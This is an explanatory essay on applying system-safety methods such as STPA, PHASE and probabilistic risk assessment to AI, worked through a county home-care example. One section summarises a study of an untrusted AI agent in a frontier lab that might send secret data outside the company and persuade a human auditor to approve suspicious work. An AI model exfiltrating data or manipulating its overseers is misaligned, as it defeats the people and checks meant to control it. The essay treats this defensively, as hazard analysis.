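Analysts can turn a hazard into a rule for the whole system by requiring its opposite. H2, for example, becomes the rule that each district's share of visits must match its share of need. No single tool can satisfy this rule, so no supplier would have tested for it.

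### Who acts on whom

The next step is to draw the control structure. A controller is a person, team or program that acts on something else and gets feedback about it.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing office | Sets requirements for each tool | Test results for each tool |
| Managers | Move home-care visits between districts | Take-up counts on the dashboard |
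| Triage score | Ranks applicants | Application forms and a year of contacts |
| Scheduling staff | Give visits to the highest-ranked applicants | Confirmation that each visit took place |
| Caseworkers | Refer residents to services | What residents say, and whether they attend |

Some of the most useful findings are gaps in the table. Irene's caseworker knew about the bus, but the managers got no feedback about it. Scheduling staff learn about the visits that took place but not about the people who got none. No one listed in the table decides which tools the county should connect.

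Carlucci and colleagues found similar gaps when they applied a related method to a generic AI company, assembled from published safety policies and other public documents. The documents named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but no one with matching authority to restrict it. The companies may have such people without disclosing it. The county could ask who has the authority to remove a connection between its own tools, since this is often unclear even when it is clear who may add one.

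### Unsafe control actions

Analysts then consider four ways each control action could lead to a hazard. The table does this for two of the county's five control actions.

| | Managers move visits out of a district | Caseworkers refer a resident to another service |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it | Another district's need has risen, and it gets no extra visits | A resident needs help the county can't give, and nobody refers her |
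| Someone does it | Residents of the district can't reach their appointments | The resident can't reach the service |
| At the wrong time or in the wrong order | Nobody has yet asked why take-up fell | The caseworker hasn't yet recorded the resident's other needs |
| For too long or not long enough | The visits stay elsewhere after the bus returns | The county stops following the resident once the service takes over |

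A complete entry names the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. An example is "Managers move visits out of a district while its residents can't reach their appointments, which leads to H2." The circumstances matter because moving visits is part of the managers' job and usually does no harm.

The last entry in the table points to a hazard that Irene's case didn't reveal. Suppose another resident, Omar, phones the office eight times in a year because he keeps falling at home. The recommender suggests a charity with a falls clinic, and from then on Omar phones the charity instead. A year later he is still falling and applies for home care. He has no recent contacts with the office, so the triage score ranks him low.

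A test of the recommender would show that it found Omar the right service. A test of the triage score on its developers' data would show that people with more contacts tend to need more help. An analyst has to consider the two tools together to see that a successful referral can lower a person's score. Improving the recommender would make the problem worse, because more people would get help elsewhere. The county could solve it by counting a referral as a contact.

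### From causes to constraints

In the last step, the analysts work out why someone might take each unsafe action. These explanations are called loss scenarios, and each one suggests a constraint that would prevent it. Competent managers might take visits away from Irene's district for any of these reasons:

| Loss scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Managers believe that missed appointments mean low demand | Nobody cuts a district's visits until a caseworker has phoned ten residents who stopped coming |
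| The dashboard shows no reasons for missed appointments | Every missed appointment has a reason or the entry "unknown" |
| The county judges managers by how few hours go unused | The county also judges them by how many qualifying residents go without care |
| Managers try to restore the visits, but the carers have taken other work | Managers keep enough carers available to reverse a cut within a month |

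The first constraint would probably have been enough for Irene, because ten phone calls would have revealed the closed bus route. The county could write software constraints into its interface contracts with suppliers.

Carlucci and colleagues also write constraints for what should happen if the system enters a hazardous state anyway. The county could require a caseworker to phone every qualifying resident who gets no visit that month. This would help even if nobody had thought of the cause, such as a phone system fault that made contacts disappear.

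### What PHASE changes for AI

Engineers designed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where nearly everyone agrees about what counts as an accident. People agree less about the harms of AI, so Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which keeps the four steps but changes what analysts look for.

In the first step, analysts list losses such as privacy and fairness as well as injury and damage. They also draw the boundary around the work of building and using a model rather than the model itself, because developers can choose the training data and the tests but have much less control over what the model learns.

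In the second step, an AI tool's role can depend on whether people have to follow its output. The sepsis model advises doctors if they are free to ignore its alerts, but it controls them if the hospital requires them to follow those alerts. The county's triage score belongs in the table of controllers only because scheduling staff have to follow its ranking.

The third step needed little change. In the fourth, Rismani and colleagues added scenarios in which the AI changes after people have designed safeguards for it, for instance because its developer retrains it or staff start using it for something new.

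The researchers tried the approach on the sepsis model, on a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and on image generators that film-makers use to sketch scenes. For the image generators, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. They identified 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in combining several models into a product, and 9 in using the product to make a video.

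Many of these scenarios involved problems between two teams rather than a faulty model. In one, the team that sets safety requirements is overloaded and delivers a new filter too late, so the product team launches with an outdated one. In another, the product team gets no feedback from the filter that checks finished images, so it doesn't learn that the filter and the image model are working badly together. Testing either model alone would not reveal this.

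The numbers are counts of possible problems, not of incidents that occurred. The lead author carried out all three analyses, the hazards were checked against expert opinion and published research, and the co-authors reviewed the results. Students in a graduate course then tried the guide, and their feedback helped improve it. This is decent evidence that people can apply the method to very different kinds of AI, but not that they find more hazards with it than with another method, or that using it makes anyone safer.

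The guide makes the work look manageable. It recommends starting with three or four controllers and four or five control actions. According to the guide, analysts can usually find two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe action. With five control actions, the county would have 20 combinations of action and type to consider. If each combination produced one unsafe action, the county would have 40 to 100 loss scenarios to examine.

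### An AI agent with access to secrets

Companies that develop the most capable AI publish plans for managing its risks. These plans mention expert workshops and internal discussions, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that they describe no systematic way of identifying hazards.

Mylius tried STPA on an AI agent that runs experiments inside such a company and can read its secret code. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so other AI models and human auditors check its work. Mylius listed 18 hazards and analyzed one, the agent sending secret data outside the company.

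Several of the possible causes involve people. The security team might notice an attempt to take data but delay shutting down the agent, because the company wants its research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist. The agent might also persuade an auditor to approve suspicious work. This requires both an auditor who can be persuaded and a channel for the agent to reach them, so closing the channel would be enough to prevent it.

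Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same arrangement. Mylius recommends using STPA to check safety cases for gaps, because one can be convincing about every hazard it mentions and still omit another. The comparison with the sketch doesn't show how much STPA adds, because the sketch was never meant to be complete and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

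Mylius also cites a pilot at Google where two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in one of the company's services. An analysis at the design stage would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. This finding is closer to evidence of prevention than the case studies are, but it is a judgement made after the incidents. It also concerns the reliability of a service rather than harm to people like Irene. A small county might not be able to afford two part-time engineers for five months.

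### Estimating how likely a loss is

STPA lists ways a loss could happen but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate likelihood. They break an accident into a sequence of events, estimate the chance of each, and combine the estimates.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this method for AI. Assessors estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, so they don't treat connected events as independent. Suppose the county expects a bus route to close in a given district about one year in ten. If one closes, there is a 50 percent chance that managers will cut the district's visits, and if they do, a 40 percent chance that someone in need will miss out. The chance of this sequence in a year is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 1 in 50.

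Nobody knows these numbers precisely, so assessors place the result in a broad band, such as between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. They also place the harm in one of six severity bands. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

The summary reports the highest level in each group of risks, so an average can't hide a serious one. But reporting only the highest level can hide many small risks that add up. If a visit could be lost in ten independent ways, each with a 1 in 50 chance, the overall chance of losing it would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.98^10), which belongs in a higher band than any of the ten separately. The assessors also tally all the scenarios, and a careful reader could notice the problem there.

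### Too many combinations

The method includes an optional check of interactions. Assessors fill in a grid that pairs aspects of an AI system, such as an ability to plan and access to the internet, and consider whether each pair creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. These aspects belong to one AI system, but an office could use the same kind of grid for its separate components.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

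| Components | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

If each combination took an hour to examine, one person could finish the pairs of 20 components in about five weeks and the triples in about seven months. Examining every combination would take around 500 years. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore suggest collecting known threats and imagining new ones instead of working through every combination. The analysis of these larger combinations then depends on what someone happens to think of.

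Analysts can learn more from checking pairs of features if they look for hazards as well as losses. Irene lost her visit because of three features, and no two of them lead to a lost visit without the third. But two of them, the missing reasons and the managers' use of take-up counts, are enough to cut her district's share of visits. This is hazard H2, and it exists even in a quiet month when everyone gets a visit.

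STPA reduces the work in another way, because analysts examine control actions rather than all possible combinations. Twenty control actions, each checked against STPA's four types of unsafe control action, give 80 cases. But each case could be unsafe in many different circumstances, and the analysts still have to think of the right ones.

### Checking the system in use

Analysis on paper can't reveal how managers and residents will really behave. The county could use four other methods to find out.

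| Method | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged deployment | Power to connect the tools in some districts before others, and results from both | Slow or rare effects, and effects that appear only when everyone uses the system |
| Whole-system simulation | Working copies of all the tools, realistic records, and assumptions about how people act | Behaviour that the assumptions leave out |
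| Audit that traces data | Records, software settings and contracts from every organisation involved | Effects that pass through totals or through people's behaviour |
| Monitoring of outcomes for people | Results for everyone who qualifies, including those who got nothing | The cause of a problem, and harm to groups too small to stand out |

**Staged deployment.** The county could connect the tools in two districts and compare those districts with the rest. If it chose the two at random, any later difference between the groups would be fairly good evidence of the connection's effect. But a three-month trial that began when Irene first applied in March would have ended in June, well before she lost her visit. It would also have missed the problem unless a bus route closed in one of the two districts. If each district has one route closure every ten years, a six-month trial in two districts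 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. A trial like this also can't show how other organisations would respond to widespread use, as insurers did when many clinics began to submit larger bills.

**Simulation.** Testers can create rare events instead of waiting for them. They could run copies of all four tools on invented residents, close a bus route in one district, and follow the queue for a year. Doubling the missed appointments in a randomly chosen district would expose the same weakness, even if no tester had thought of a bus closure. However, the result depends on how the testers represent the managers. If they assume that managers never move visits, every simulated resident in Irene's position will get a visit. The suppliers would also have to provide copies of their tools, and some might refuse.

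**Audits that trace data.** An auditor could follow Irene's remark about her brother from the recording to the rent office. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a possible future in which auditors would also need to trace conclusions. In its scenario, a welfare agency's software gives an applicant a high risk score, perhaps because her postcode is correlated with ethnicity. Other agencies' software treats the score as a warning, and over time the system starts to work as a general rating of citizens that nobody designed. An auditor at any one agency might find only a score that staff were allowed to use. According to the paper, no such system is known to exist yet, but the scenario suggests that auditors should follow scores, as well as names and addresses, from office to office.

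Access is the main difficulty. Wisakanto and colleagues note that internal auditors usually see more than outside auditors but are less independent. When several organisations are involved, even an internal auditor is an outsider to most of them.

**Monitoring outcomes.** Suppose 60 qualifying residents in Irene's district apply each month and 20 go without a visit. After the cut from 40 visits to 34, 26 go without. If the number of applicants typically varies by about 8 from month to month, the six extra people without a visit won't stand out at first. Over a year there would be 72 of them against a typical variation of about 28, so the county would probably notice. During that year, all four tools would still look successful by their own measures.

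The county can monitor outcomes without guessing the cause in advance, so this may be the best choice for an office that can carry out only one of the four methods. But some residents will already have gone without care by the time the figures are clear. An STPA could shorten the delay by showing which figures to watch. After listing H2, for example, the analysts would know to compare visits with need in each district every month.

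### Where to draw the boundary

All of these results depend on what the analysts include. If they included only the county service's software, they would leave out the managers, and nobody would consider whether moving visits could be unsafe. If they included the whole county government, they would cover the managers but not the bus company.

STPA analysts normally draw the system boundary around what the organisation can control. The county can't stop a company from closing a route, but it can treat closures as outside events and plan for them. A supplier might prefer a narrower boundary because it makes the product look safer. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can choose to leave out people and organisations as well as include them, but argue that listing the losses first makes omissions easier to see and challenge. That works only if people outside the team, preferably including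 residents, read the list.

### Different analysts, different hazards

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make people's judgements open to inspection rather than to remove them. Analysts' probability estimates would plausibly differ too, and experts who reviewed the method by Wisakanto and colleagues asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their estimates before they begin.

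Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists of hazards. The overlap can also be used to estimate roughly how many hazards they all missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. If one analyst finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the first analyst found two thirds of the second's hazards. If the first analyst also found two thirds of all the hazards, the total is about 30. Together the two found 25, so they missed about five. The calculation assumes that the analysts worked independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Some are harder to find than others, so the real number missed is probably higher.

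### Changes after the review

An assessment that is correct when it is finished can be wrong a year later. Dobbe (2022) warns in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems tend to drift towards greater risk as safeguards weaken, often under financial or political pressure.

This can happen without any change to the software. Suppose caseworkers agree to phone every qualifying resident who got no visit. In the first month, they reach everyone. By the sixth, they are short of time and phone only the people they remember. By the end of the year, a new caseworker doesn't know the rule. Each step is understandable when staff are busy. Carlucci and colleagues used a method designed to find such gradual changes by examining how ordinary work varies from day to day. They recommend regularly checking whether safeguards still work, in addition to testing the model.

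The county could review the system again after particular events, such as a software update or a new connection between tools. It would also need to track measures such as the share of promised phone calls that caseworkers make, because they could stop making them without any event that would trigger a review.

### Do these methods prevent harm?

There is little direct evidence that system-level methods reduce harm from AI. The studies by Rismani, Mylius and Carlucci and their colleagues show that analysts can apply these methods to AI and identify plausible hazards. None compares what happened to people in organisations that used the methods with what happened to people in organisations that didn't. A long list of hazards could do harm if managers took it as proof that the system was safe and never acted on the hazards.

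It would be fairly easy to test how well the methods find hazards. Researchers could build a simulated benefit office with ten known hazards and give it to several teams, some using STPA and others their usual review. They could then count how many hazards each team found and how long it took. Testing whether the methods prevent harm would take longer. A state could randomly choose which counties carry out an STPA before connecting their tools, then compare how many qualifying residents in each county go without care over the next two years.
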